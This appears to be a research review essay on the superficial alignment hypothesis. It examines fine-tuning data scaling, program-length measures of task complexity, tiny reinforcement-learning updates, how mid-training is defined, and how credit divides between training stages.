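The s1 results suggest that the benefit of more fine-tuning examples depends on the test. The fair comparison with the 2024 curves is between the random 1,000 examples and the whole collection, because the s1K examples were carefully selected. On MATH500, the random examples already scored above 90%, and the whole collection, which is 59 times as large, added only 2.2 points. On AIME 2024, it added 16.6 points, or five questions out of 30. The s1K set achieved most of that gain with only 1,000 examples.

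Muennighoff and colleagues say that the whole collection offers no substantial gain over s1K, but their 95% confidence interval for the difference on AIME runs from −13 to +20 points, so a considerable gain is still possible. They also list models of the same size fine-tuned on more data. On AIME 2024, Bespoke-32B scored 63.3% with 17,000 examples and DeepSeek's distilled model scored 72.6% with 800,000, compared with 50.0% for their own model without extra controls on its thinking.

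If those scores lay on one power law, going from 1,000 to 800,000 examples would imply a $b$ of about 18, a much flatter curve than those for GSM8K. This is a rough estimate, because the solutions came from different teachers and AIME is a different test. Adding examples probably still improves a strong base model, but by less than it would improve a weaker one.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why small sets might work only in some cases. In its mathematical model, keeping only a small set of hard examples works best when data is abundant and its source is good. Otherwise, keeping everything works better. LIMO and s1 had large collections to choose from and strong models to write solutions.

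A weaker base model still benefits from more fine-tuning data when the solutions are long. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B scored over 70% on MATH500 after fine-tuning on long solutions, and was still improving at 3.5 billion tokens. With short solutions, it levelled off earlier and at a lower score. There also seems to be a minimum number of long solutions needed. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model consistently solved medium-level problems only after fine-tuning on at least 500 long solutions in DeepSeek-R1's style.

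### Varying the model, the examples and the passes

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) notes that base models differ widely in how much they gain from long solutions, and calls for quantitative research on why. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares four base models, but varies the teacher that wrote the solutions rather than the number of solutions.

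In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) come closer to the experiment that would settle the matter. They fine-tuned three recent base models on nested sets of 200 to 51,200 long solutions and varied the number of passes over each set. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. All runs made 51,200 updates.

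| Examples | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B did as well with 400 examples as with 3,200, whereas Qwen3-4B did best with 6,400 and scored less than half as much with 400. The starting model therefore affects how small a fine-tuning set can be. Olmo may have needed fewer examples because they came from its own post-training data, which probably resembles the reasoning traces in its mid-training. Qwen3-4B memorised its examples faster, so it might have done better on 400 with fewer passes over them.

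The results also cast doubt on the scores for small sets in the 2024 curves, which may be low partly because the models trained too little. Raghavendra and colleagues always used three passes, so their small models made about 150 updates with 100 examples and about 1,400 with 7,500.

In another of Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, Olmo3-7B scored 22.1% after four passes through 1,600 mathematical solutions. Increasing the number of solutions to 6,400 raised the score to 24.1%, while making 16 passes through the original 1,600 raised it to 35.5%. Adding solutions also helped at 16 passes, where going from 400 to 1,600 raised the score from 26.1% to 35.5%, though this also meant four times as many updates. When a much weaker teacher model wrote the solutions, the same increase in solutions added only 0.2 points.

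Much of the benefit of repetition came from learning to finish answers. Olmo completed 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Failure to finish might also explain why Phi-4-Mini got worse. If Xu and colleagues used the same settings for LIMO as for their own fine-tuning, the model was updated only about 32 times, which may have been enough for it to start writing long solutions but not to end them reliably. GSM8K solutions are short, so the 2024 models probably had less trouble finishing.

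Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that this kind of fine-tuning may mostly bring out existing abilities. Their evidence is that fine-tuning on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. The model was therefore unlikely to be learning the answers, but a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many useful steps.

The three models don't include a base model trained on little mathematics, so the experiment can't show what mathematical mid-training contributes. To measure that, someone would have to take one model before and after such a stage and fine-tune both versions on sets of increasing size, with enough passes over each set.

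### More tokens or better reasoning?

One objection to LIMO and s1 is that their long solutions may only teach the model to write more before it answers. The higher scores would then come from extra computation at answer time rather than from better mathematics. Ye and colleagues' results for LIMO make this plausible. Models trained on the best solutions in their data scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than models trained on the worst, and they also wrote longer answers.

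Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone would be enough, but a majority vote over up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match the fine-tuned one. When they fine-tuned Qwen on the 1,000 longest solutions in their collection instead of s1K, it scored lower on AIME and MATH500, though slightly higher on GPQA. Solution length alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

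The separate attempts in the voting test can't correct each other, so a better control would make the original model keep working on a single answer. Muennighoff and colleagues did this with their fine-tuned model by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. Its AIME score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more questions. Doing the same with the original Qwen would show how much of the gain needs fine-tuning.

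The objection also weakens claims of new mathematical ability more than it weakens the superficial alignment hypothesis. If 817 examples mainly teach a model to keep working and check its steps, its mathematical ability must have come from earlier training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports a similar interpretation for larger fine-tuning efforts. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially scored an average of 27 points higher than the original, but most of that gap disappeared once the original had also adapted to the test tasks through reinforcement learning.

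## Measuring superficiality by program length

Fine-tuning experiments like LIMO cannot settle whether post-training is superficial without a standard for what counts as a small amount of training. The number of examples is an imprecise measure, since one example may be a short answer and another 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Other researchers have supported the superficial alignment hypothesis by changing very few weights, or only the prompt, and these changes are hard to compare with a number of examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a common unit, the length in bits of a program that gets the model to do the task.

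They found that a model needs a much shorter program after post-training than after pretraining. But they tested no checkpoint from just after mid-training, so they can't tell whether mid-training or post-training made the difference.

### Task complexity

A task $T$ consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability distribution $p$ over them, a set of possible outputs, and a function $S(x, y)$ that scores output $y$ for input $x$. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

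$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[S(x, P(x))\big].$$

The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program may also have free access to a model with weights $\theta$. Written $P_\theta$, it can run the model or even train it further, and the weights don't count towards its length:

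$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task at that score. The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks with many inputs and imperfect answers.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many useful tasks, the first length is large but the second is small when $\theta$ is a pretrained model. Both conditions must hold. For example, adding two whole numbers would not support the hypothesis, because a few bytes of ordinary code can do it without a model.

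A toy example is the task of naming the capital of a country drawn at random from a list of 200. Without a model, the program has to store the answers. Suppose the code takes 100 bytes and each pair of country and capital takes 20. With a model, 150 bytes might be enough to put the country's name into "The capital of … is" and return the next words the model writes. If that gives the right answer for 85% of the countries, the program can score higher by also storing some of the capitals the model gets wrong.

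| Target score | Length without the model | Length with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3,500 bytes | 150 bytes |
| 90% | 3,700 bytes | 350 bytes |
| 100% | 4,100 bytes | 750 bytes |

If no shorter programs exist, the model contains 3,350 bytes of information about the task at all three target scores. But the program that still has to be written is five times as long for a perfect score as for 85%.

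### Prompts, training data and weight updates as programs

No general procedure can find the shortest program, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs of three kinds and recorded the length and score of each.

The first kind of program contains a prompt with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. It stores the prompt in compressed form and uses the model to decompress it. A token to which the model gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 4 bits for 1/16. A 150-token worked example that averages 1 bit per token therefore takes about 19 bytes.

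The second kind contains compressed training data. The program decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, repeats this for each remaining batch, and then answers the test questions with the updated model. The better the model predicts the examples, the less space they take. The full mathematics set, which extends GSM8K's training questions to 395,000 examples, takes about 30 million bits (3.75 megabytes), or less than 10 bytes per example.

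The third kind stores a change to the weights, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest such update has 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At 16 bits each, they take up about 16 kilobytes per matrix, and a model has hundreds of matrices.

The length also includes the Python script, typically a few hundred bytes, but not the software libraries it uses. It doesn't include the work of finding the program either. A LoRA update may have taken hours of training on the full dataset, but the length includes only the finished update.

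### Short programs for pretrained models

The experiments used three open models: Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case.

With an empty prompt, no pretrained model scored above 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of those bytes were probably the script, which would leave less than 200 for the examples. Text that short can hardly teach a model arithmetic, so the result is good evidence that the pretrained model could already solve most of these problems.

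Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes. The last 6.2 points took about 275 times as much space as everything before them, and even the largest programs scored barely higher. Whether adaptation looks superficial therefore depends on the target score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one, so they report the whole curve of score against length.

In translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The best IFEval scores took a longer program, at slightly over 1.25 megabytes. The shortest programs generally did best when they used prompts, medium-length programs when they used training data, and the longest when they used weight updates.

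The common unit also helps with earlier disputes. Under the new definition, Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves don't refute the hypothesis, because a higher target may need a longer program. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only a model's output layer and concluded that reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge. In the new tests, this method produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did, so its failure is only weak evidence that no short program exists.

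Some evidence for the hypothesis looks weaker when measured by program length. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per weight, but for a model with 3 billion parameters that still comes to 375 megabytes, a hundred times the size of the compressed mathematics set.

### Checkpoints before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. No program they tried got the randomly initialised Olmo above 1.1% on GSM8K. The table shows the best scores after pretraining and the approximate program length at which each score levelled off.

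| Pretrained model | Test | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

For the post-trained models, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. That is 1.25 kilobytes, slightly more than the "less than a kilobyte" in the paper's conclusion. Post-training thus appears to have shortened the necessary program by a factor of about 500 for Olmo on GSM8K, 2,500 for Olmo on IFEval and 5 million for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. The best scores also improved, with SmolLM3 reaching 82.8% on GSM8K.

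The factor of 5 million is probably far too high. Storing SmolLM3's roughly 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes almost exactly 6.2 gigabytes, so the best program was probably a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. If training is exactly reproducible, a program could instead store the mathematics set used to train that model, which takes 3.75 megabytes compressed, and repeat the training to get the same weights. The factor would then be about 3,000. The researchers tested a program containing the whole set, but they tried different learning rates for it, which may be why it did not match the full copy.

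Part of the remaining difference may come from training on the test tasks, since a model already trained on a task needs little further instruction to do it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training data included material based on GSM8K's training questions and on IFEval's rules.

### Mid-training inside the gap

For both models, the "pretrained" checkpoint comes from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training, and the "post-trained" checkpoint is the finished assistant. The paper attributes the whole change between them to post-training, although mid-training used many more tokens.

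| Model | Mid-training tokens | Post-training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |

These figures count training on long documents as mid-training. According to *SmolLM3*, the Hugging Face post that introduced the model, mathematics made up 10% of the data in the second stage and 13% in the third. The second stage added FineMath and MegaMath, and the third added instruction and reasoning data. The third stage alone had 1.1 trillion tokens, about 143 billion of them mathematical, nearly four times as many tokens as in all of post-training. The learning rate also decayed during the third stage, so the earlier checkpoint missed the benefit of the decay too.

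Hugging Face calls all three of these stages pretraining and uses "mid-training" for a later one, so by its definitions the checkpoint labelled "pretrained" comes from partway through pretraining.

Nobody appears to have measured program lengths for either model just after mid-training, but indirect evidence suggests that the programs would be much shorter by then. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a later model from the same family, gives a GSM8K score of 75.2% for the finished Olmo 3 7B base model, which has had mid-training but no post-training. No program, however long, got the earlier checkpoint above 67.6%. If the test prompt contained a few worked examples, as is usual for base models, it would count as a program of roughly a kilobyte. The two tests may have used different prompts and scoring, but the result makes it likely that much of the shortening happened before post-training.

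Because Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, someone could test this directly by running the same search on the model before and after mid-training.

### Smaller updates through reinforcement learning

The searches for weight updates used supervised fine-tuning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found that reinforcement learning can work with much smaller ones. Their method, TinyLoRA, first splits each weight matrix into standard components and keeps the largest, $U\Sigma V^\top$. It then trains only a short list of numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which combine fixed random matrices $P_i$:

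$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Many matrices can share the same list, so the update can shrink to a single number for the whole model. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%. The size of these gains is uncertain because a table in the same paper gives a starting score of 88.2%, taken from Zeng and colleagues.

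Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to the task, and a model trained on it has to store them along with the useful parts. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per answer, but that bit indicates whether the answer was right. They also propose that the model already has the knowledge and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

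The Qwen model in that test had already been post-trained. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more relevant here because it had been through only Qwen's mathematical stage. The table shows its scores after GRPO with updates of different sizes. The sizes assume 16 bits per number and exclude the script.

| Numbers trained | Size | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 72.5% | 62.0% |
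| 392 | 784 bytes | 86.0% | 74.8% |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 87.0% | 78.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 15.2 gigabytes | 90.2% | 80.2% |

After the mathematical stage, an update of less than a kilobyte achieved most of the gain from training every weight. This is the closest available measurement of a mid-trained model, but it doesn't show that the mathematical stage made the update shorter, because Morris and colleagues didn't run the same test on the general Qwen2.5-7B base model. Some of the gain may also come from adapting to the prompt format, and memorised questions make the MATH500 scores unreliable.

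The same method needed about ten times as many numbers for Llama as for Qwen to reach an equal score. The paper suggests that differences in architecture or pretraining may be responsible. That would fit the OctoThinker results.

Reinforcement learning might also find shorter programs for the Olmo and SmolLM3 checkpoints from before mid-training, but it may not help much, since Mao and colleagues found that it did little for early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2. The measured gap between two checkpoints therefore depends on how well the search works on each, as well as on what the models have learned.

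### One hypothesis for each checkpoint

LIMA's version of the hypothesis needs a line between pretraining and alignment. Task complexity needs only a set of weights, so researchers can apply it after any stage. If $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots$ are the checkpoints at the end of successive stages, the contribution of stage $i$ to a task is

$$\Delta_i = C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{i-1}) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta_i).$$

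In the toy example, suppose the target is 90% and a 350-byte program is still needed to reach it after pretraining. If mid-training on geography shortens that program to 150 bytes, its contribution is the 200 bytes saved, whether it counts as pretraining or post-training. The hypothesis then becomes a separate claim about each checkpoint, that the program still needed to reach the target is short.

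A training stage's contribution can be negative. Olmo 3's long-document stage lowered its mathematics scores, so some targets probably needed a longer program afterwards. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in some models, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model gives its answer. It also lists the task-complexity paper by Vergara-Browne and colleagues among works that qualify the hypothesis, although that paper interprets its short programs as evidence for the hypothesis.

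These contributions are hard to estimate because the measured lengths are only upper bounds. If the best programs found for two checkpoints take 625 and 1.25 kilobytes, the true difference could be anything up to 625 kilobytes, or even negative. A small bound still proves that a short program exists, but a large one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter program.

The claim that the task is complex without a model is even harder to test. A program can always include a trained model, so about 14 gigabytes is enough for anything that Olmo 3 7B can do. Nobody has proved that solving GSM8K needs anywhere near that much. It is reasonable to assume, though unproven, that a program without a model would have to be long, since it must process ordinary language as well as calculate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measure only the length of a program that has access to the model, and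 do not estimate how much information the model contains.

Program length is also a poor measure of how much computation training takes. It excludes the computation Morris and colleagues used to find their 26-byte update, which took three passes of GRPO through GSM8K's training questions. It also excludes earlier training. SmolLM3's final version needed only about a kilobyte, but the model had already gone through trillions of tokens of mid-training. A model that had memorised the GSM8K answers would need an equally short program, so program length can't show whether a model learned mathematics in the earlier stages or just memorised the test answers.

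## Where the boundary could be drawn

Program length can be measured from any checkpoint, but most of the argument about the superficial alignment hypothesis still depends on separating pretraining from post-training. Whether a mathematical stage between the two counts as pretraining depends on the criterion used. The main candidates are when the stage occurs, its training objective, the format of its data, who or what wrote the data, and the number of tokens.

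### Competing definitions

In their survey, Tu and colleagues distinguish mid-training from post-training mainly by the training objective. Mid-training keeps the next-token objective of pretraining, while post-training uses specialised objectives. They also found that developers use the term "mid-training" for quite different things. Microsoft used it for adding multilingual text and long documents when training phi-3.5, Yi-Lightning's developers for a controlled shift in the data, and OLMo 2's developers for learning-rate annealing and data mixing.

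*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) places mid-training between general pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but elsewhere calls it a stage "in LLM pretraining". The survey identifies mid-training by better data, a falling learning rate or longer documents, and does not require all three. Its comparison includes DeepSeek-V3, although it lists no annealing phase for that model, only two phases that extended the length of text it could handle.

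Other definitions rely on size. Wang and colleagues require compute and token counts between those of pretraining and post-training, and a marked change in the data. They also allow changes to the model's architecture. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly describes a "computational middle ground". Liu and colleagues accept any intermediate phase, which typically uses less data than pretraining and more than fine-tuning.

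All of these definitions place mid-training between pretraining and post-training, so they can't be used to assign it to either side. They also leave it unclear which models went through mid-training. Tu and colleagues distinguish mid-training from continued pretraining by whether the developer keeps part of the original data mixture and continues from the original learning rate. OctoThinker was made without access to Meta's data, so it is probably continued pretraining by this test, as it is by Wolfe's. Yet Tu and colleagues cite its results as evidence of what mid-training can do.

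### Five criteria for pretraining

The boundary could be drawn by position, so that a stage counts as pretraining if it comes before any post-training of the same model. This rule is easy to apply but arbitrary, since one could equally count everything after the main pretraining run as post-training. The effect of position is also hard to test on its own, because moving a stage changes the model it starts from. *PRISM* applied one mid-training recipe to three checkpoints of Granite-4 Micro. The model scored 9.4% and 10.0% on AIME 2024 when mid-training came before the long-document stage, and 23.6% when it came after. *PRISM* acknowledges that the last checkpoint may have been a better model to begin with.

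If the boundary is drawn by training objective, any next-token training on whole texts is pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning differs only in computing the loss on responses alone, which is a small difference to base a theory on. Marchenko and colleagues' 100-billion-token stage would then count as post-training despite its size, while RRV and colleagues' extra stage would count as pretraining, even though the Llama model had already been post-trained.

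The boundary could be drawn by format, with documents counted as pretraining data and prompts paired with answers counted as post-training data. Mixtures like Olmo 3's contain both kinds, with no checkpoint between them, so nobody can compare a model's scores from before and after the boundary.

If the boundary is drawn by the source of the data, text that people wrote is pretraining data, and a post-trained model's output is post-training data. Tu and colleagues report that most popular ways of making synthetic mid-training data rely on language models, which write new text, extract questions and answers from web pages, or rework existing problems. OctoThinker's Long branch is the clearest case where the source of the data conflicts with how and when the model was trained on it. The model learned by next-token prediction, before any post-training of its own, but post-trained models had written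 or rewritten at least 85% of its final data mixture.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, uses the source of the data differently. It divides methods by whether a model learns from its own attempts (on-policy) or from text produced elsewhere (off-policy). The survey covers only post-training, but extending its division to earlier stages would group mid-training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with fine-tuning on the same solutions. The boundary would then fall just before reinforcement learning.

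The number of training tokens is the worst general criterion for drawing the boundary. Mo and colleagues list an annealing phase of 40 million tokens for Llama 3 405B, out of 15 trillion. The fine-tuning in Akter and colleagues' experiments used roughly 48 billion, over a thousand times as many. At the other extreme, the second of Qwen3's three stages used 5 trillion tokens, about as many as the first stage of OLMo 2.

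The table applies the criteria to the main cases. "Pre" means a stage looks like pretraining by that criterion, and "Post" means it looks like post-training. The last column gives token counts instead, because no threshold would sort the stages into "Pre" and "Post".

| Stage | Position | Objective | Format | Source | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, mathematical stage | Pre | Pre | Pre | Pre | 500B |
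| Qwen2.5-Math, corpus v2 | Pre | Pre | Mixed | Mixed | Over 1T |
| OctoThinker Long, second stage | Pre | Pre | Mixed | Mostly post | 20B |
| Zhang and colleagues' synthetic problems | Pre | Pre | Post | Neither (a program) | About 1B |
| *PRISM* | Pre | Pre | Mixed | Mixed | 27B |
| Olmo 3, mid-training | Pre | Pre | Mixed | Mixed | 100B |
| MiMo-7B, third stage | Pre | Pre | Mixed | Mixed | Part of 25T |
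| Tan and colleagues' thinking mid-training | Pre | Mixed | Mostly pre | Mixed | 11B |
| RRV and colleagues' self-generated solutions | Post | Pre | Post | Post | Up to about 0.5M solutions |

Only DeepSeekMath's stage looks like pretraining by every criterion. Most of the later stages still come before post-training and use the pretraining loss, but their data has become more like post-training data. LIMA described pretraining as learning from raw text, which gives more weight to the data's format and source than to the other criteria. Reasoning traces generated by DeepSeek-R1 are not raw text in the ordinary sense, regardless of the loss used to train on them.

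### What happens to the hypothesis

The next table shows how much of the final score came from post-training under each choice of boundary. The Granite scores are averages over PRISM's three mathematics tests, and the other scores are from MATH.

| Model | Before the mathematical stage | After it | Final | Post-training's part if mid-training is pretraining | If mid-training is post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
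| Granite-3.3 8B | 9.0% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 7% | 83% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 12.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% | 30% | 76% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 44.2% | 50.4% | 75.1% | 33% | 41% |

These proportions are rough, partly because the DeepSeek and Qwen teams used different prompts before and after post-training. For Granite, the choice of boundary nearly determines whether the result supports the hypothesis. For DeepSeekMath, it turns a moderately good result for the hypothesis into a bad one. It matters much less for Qwen2-Math, which had learned most of its mathematics before the special stage. Even under the definition most favorable to the hypothesis, about a third of Qwen2-Math's final score came from post-training, which is hard to reconcile with abilities coming "almost entirely" from pretraining.

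Drawing the line by format or source gives no such table, because a developer can measure the effect of one kind of data only by removing it and training again. Olmo 3 lost 5.6 points in mathematics without instructions and reasoning traces, but that figure applies to one particular mixture and depends on the text that replaced them.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that none of this matters, because the claim was about chat style. LIMA tested which responses people preferred, and reinforcement learning on competition problems is hardly alignment in that sense. Later papers have blurred the difference between alignment and post-training. For example, the abstract of *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces LIMA's "alignment" with "post-training" when it restates the claim.

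This reply defends only half of the hypothesis, because LIMA also claimed that a model's capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and solving mathematics problems is surely a capability. The reply also doesn't restore the old boundary, since mid-training teaches style as well. On MATH500 problems, Granite's median answer grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 during PRISM's mid-training, then shortened to 1,700 during reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues also report that a mixture with as little as 1% instruction data significantly reduces how much instruction tuning a model needs later.

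A critic would object to the other way to defend the hypothesis, which is to count every earlier stage as pretraining. Suppose a developer moves a fine-tuning set into the decay phase, much as MiniCPM's developers did with some of theirs. The base model then scores higher and post-training adds less, so the hypothesis appears better supported, although the model has trained on the same examples. If supporters can always move the line to just before the last stage, it's hard to see what result would count against the hypothesis.

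The objection that the hypothesis is empty is right if its defenders move the boundary after seeing the results. It is wrong if they fix the boundary beforehand, because the last stage of training can still add a lot. Reinforcement learning raised the mid-trained Granite's score on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, from 29.1% to 51.5%. Learning the answer format may account for part of this gain, but a defender would have to show that. For a mid-trained model, the hypothesis makes different claims depending on where the boundary is drawn, and some of them look false.

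### Why credit may not divide

Both sides assume that a model's ability can be split between stages. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* writes the finished model as

$$M_{\text{post}}[M_{\text{mid}}[M_{\text{pre}}[M_{\text{rand}}]]],$$

where $M_{\text{rand}}$ is the randomly initialised model and each stage works on the result of the one before. Such a chain doesn't have to break down into a sum, just as no part of a rectangle's area belongs to its width alone.

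One can test whether it does by training with and without each stage. Let $S_0$ be the score with neither mid-training nor reinforcement learning, $S_M$ the score with mid-training only, $S_R$ with reinforcement learning only, and $S_{MR}$ with both. The interaction is

$$I = (S_{MR} - S_M) - (S_R - S_0).$$

If $I$ is zero, reinforcement learning adds the same amount with or without mid-training, so the total gain can be split cleanly between the two stages. If $I$ is positive, part of the gain appears only when the model has gone through both stages.

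The same quantity can be written as $(S_{MR} - S_R) - (S_M - S_0)$, which is convenient for Granite-3.3 because PRISM reports the first difference directly. When both models being compared had reinforcement learning, mid-training added about 37 points in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science. When neither had it, mid-training added 39.8, 8.5 and 6.6. The table also shows how many points, and what share of the total gain, are credited to reinforcement learning when it is credited first and when mid-training is credited first.

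| Subject | Total gain | Interaction | RL's part, mid-training credited first | RL's part, RL credited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.6 | −2.8 | 3.8 (9%) | 6.6 (15%) |
| Code | 18.1 | +5.5 | 9.6 (53%) | 4.1 (23%) |
| Science | 29.0 | −1.6 | 22.4 (77%) | 24.0 (83%) |

For code, reinforcement learning gets either a quarter of the credit or more than half, depending on the order in which the stages are credited. The models are the same in both columns. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does, would give reinforcement learning 38%, but that splits the interaction evenly by convention and doesn't show what the model learned at each stage.

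The interactions in mathematics and science are small enough to be noise, since the team gave its gaps only to the nearest point and each comparison rests on one run. The mathematics average also hides two opposite effects:

- On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning added 3.7 points after mid-training and at most about 1 without it, so the interaction is positive.
- On MATH500, the average implies that reinforcement learning alone brought the base model from 26.1% to roughly 45%. After mid-training it added only 3.7 points, which makes the interaction about −15.

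This is probably because AIME was too hard for the base model to begin improving on, while the mid-trained model had little room left to improve on MATH500. The sign of the interaction can therefore depend on how hard the test is.

Whether mid-training appears to make reinforcement learning more effective can also depend on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. In code, reinforcement learning added more points to the mid-trained model's score than to the base model's, but it roughly tripled the base model's score and did not quite double the mid-trained model's.

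### Claims that can still fail

To avoid these problems, the hypothesis has to specify the starting checkpoint, the kind of further training, and the measure. The program-length version from Vergara-Browne and colleagues can do this, provided the target score and the maximum program length are fixed in advance.

The same can be done with points or numbers of examples. According to each claim below, some further training or some kind of data makes little difference. Published results already provide evidence about each claim.

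| Starting checkpoint | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 after PRISM's mid-training | Reinforcement learning adds under 5 points in mathematics | True (3.8) |
| Granite-3.3 after PRISM's mid-training | Reinforcement learning adds under 5 points on GPQA-Diamond | False (22.4) |
| Granite-3.3 base model | Reinforcement learning adds under 5 points in mathematics | False (about 7) |
| Olmo3-7B base model | Fine-tuning on 400 long solutions works about as well as on 3,200, with equal updates | True (38.4% and 38.5%) |
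| Qwen3-4B base model | The same | False (12.4% and 25.7%) |
| Olmo 3 before mid-training | Leaving out instructions and traces costs under 5 points in mathematics | False (5.6) |

The 5-point limit is only an illustration, chosen after the results were known, and a proper test would set it before training. But the table does show that the old wording leaves out the subject and the checkpoint, and changing either one can reverse the answer.

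The most useful claim of this kind, still untested, is that a model mid-trained only on human-written mathematics would gain as much from reinforcement learning as one mid-trained on the same number of tokens generated by post-trained models. To test it, researchers would need to start both models from the same checkpoint, one that had seen little synthetic text, give them identical reinforcement learning, and compare them on a competition held after all the training data was collected. If the model trained on human-written mathematics did much worse, some of what is now called pretraining would really be a way of transferring the effects of another model's post-training.
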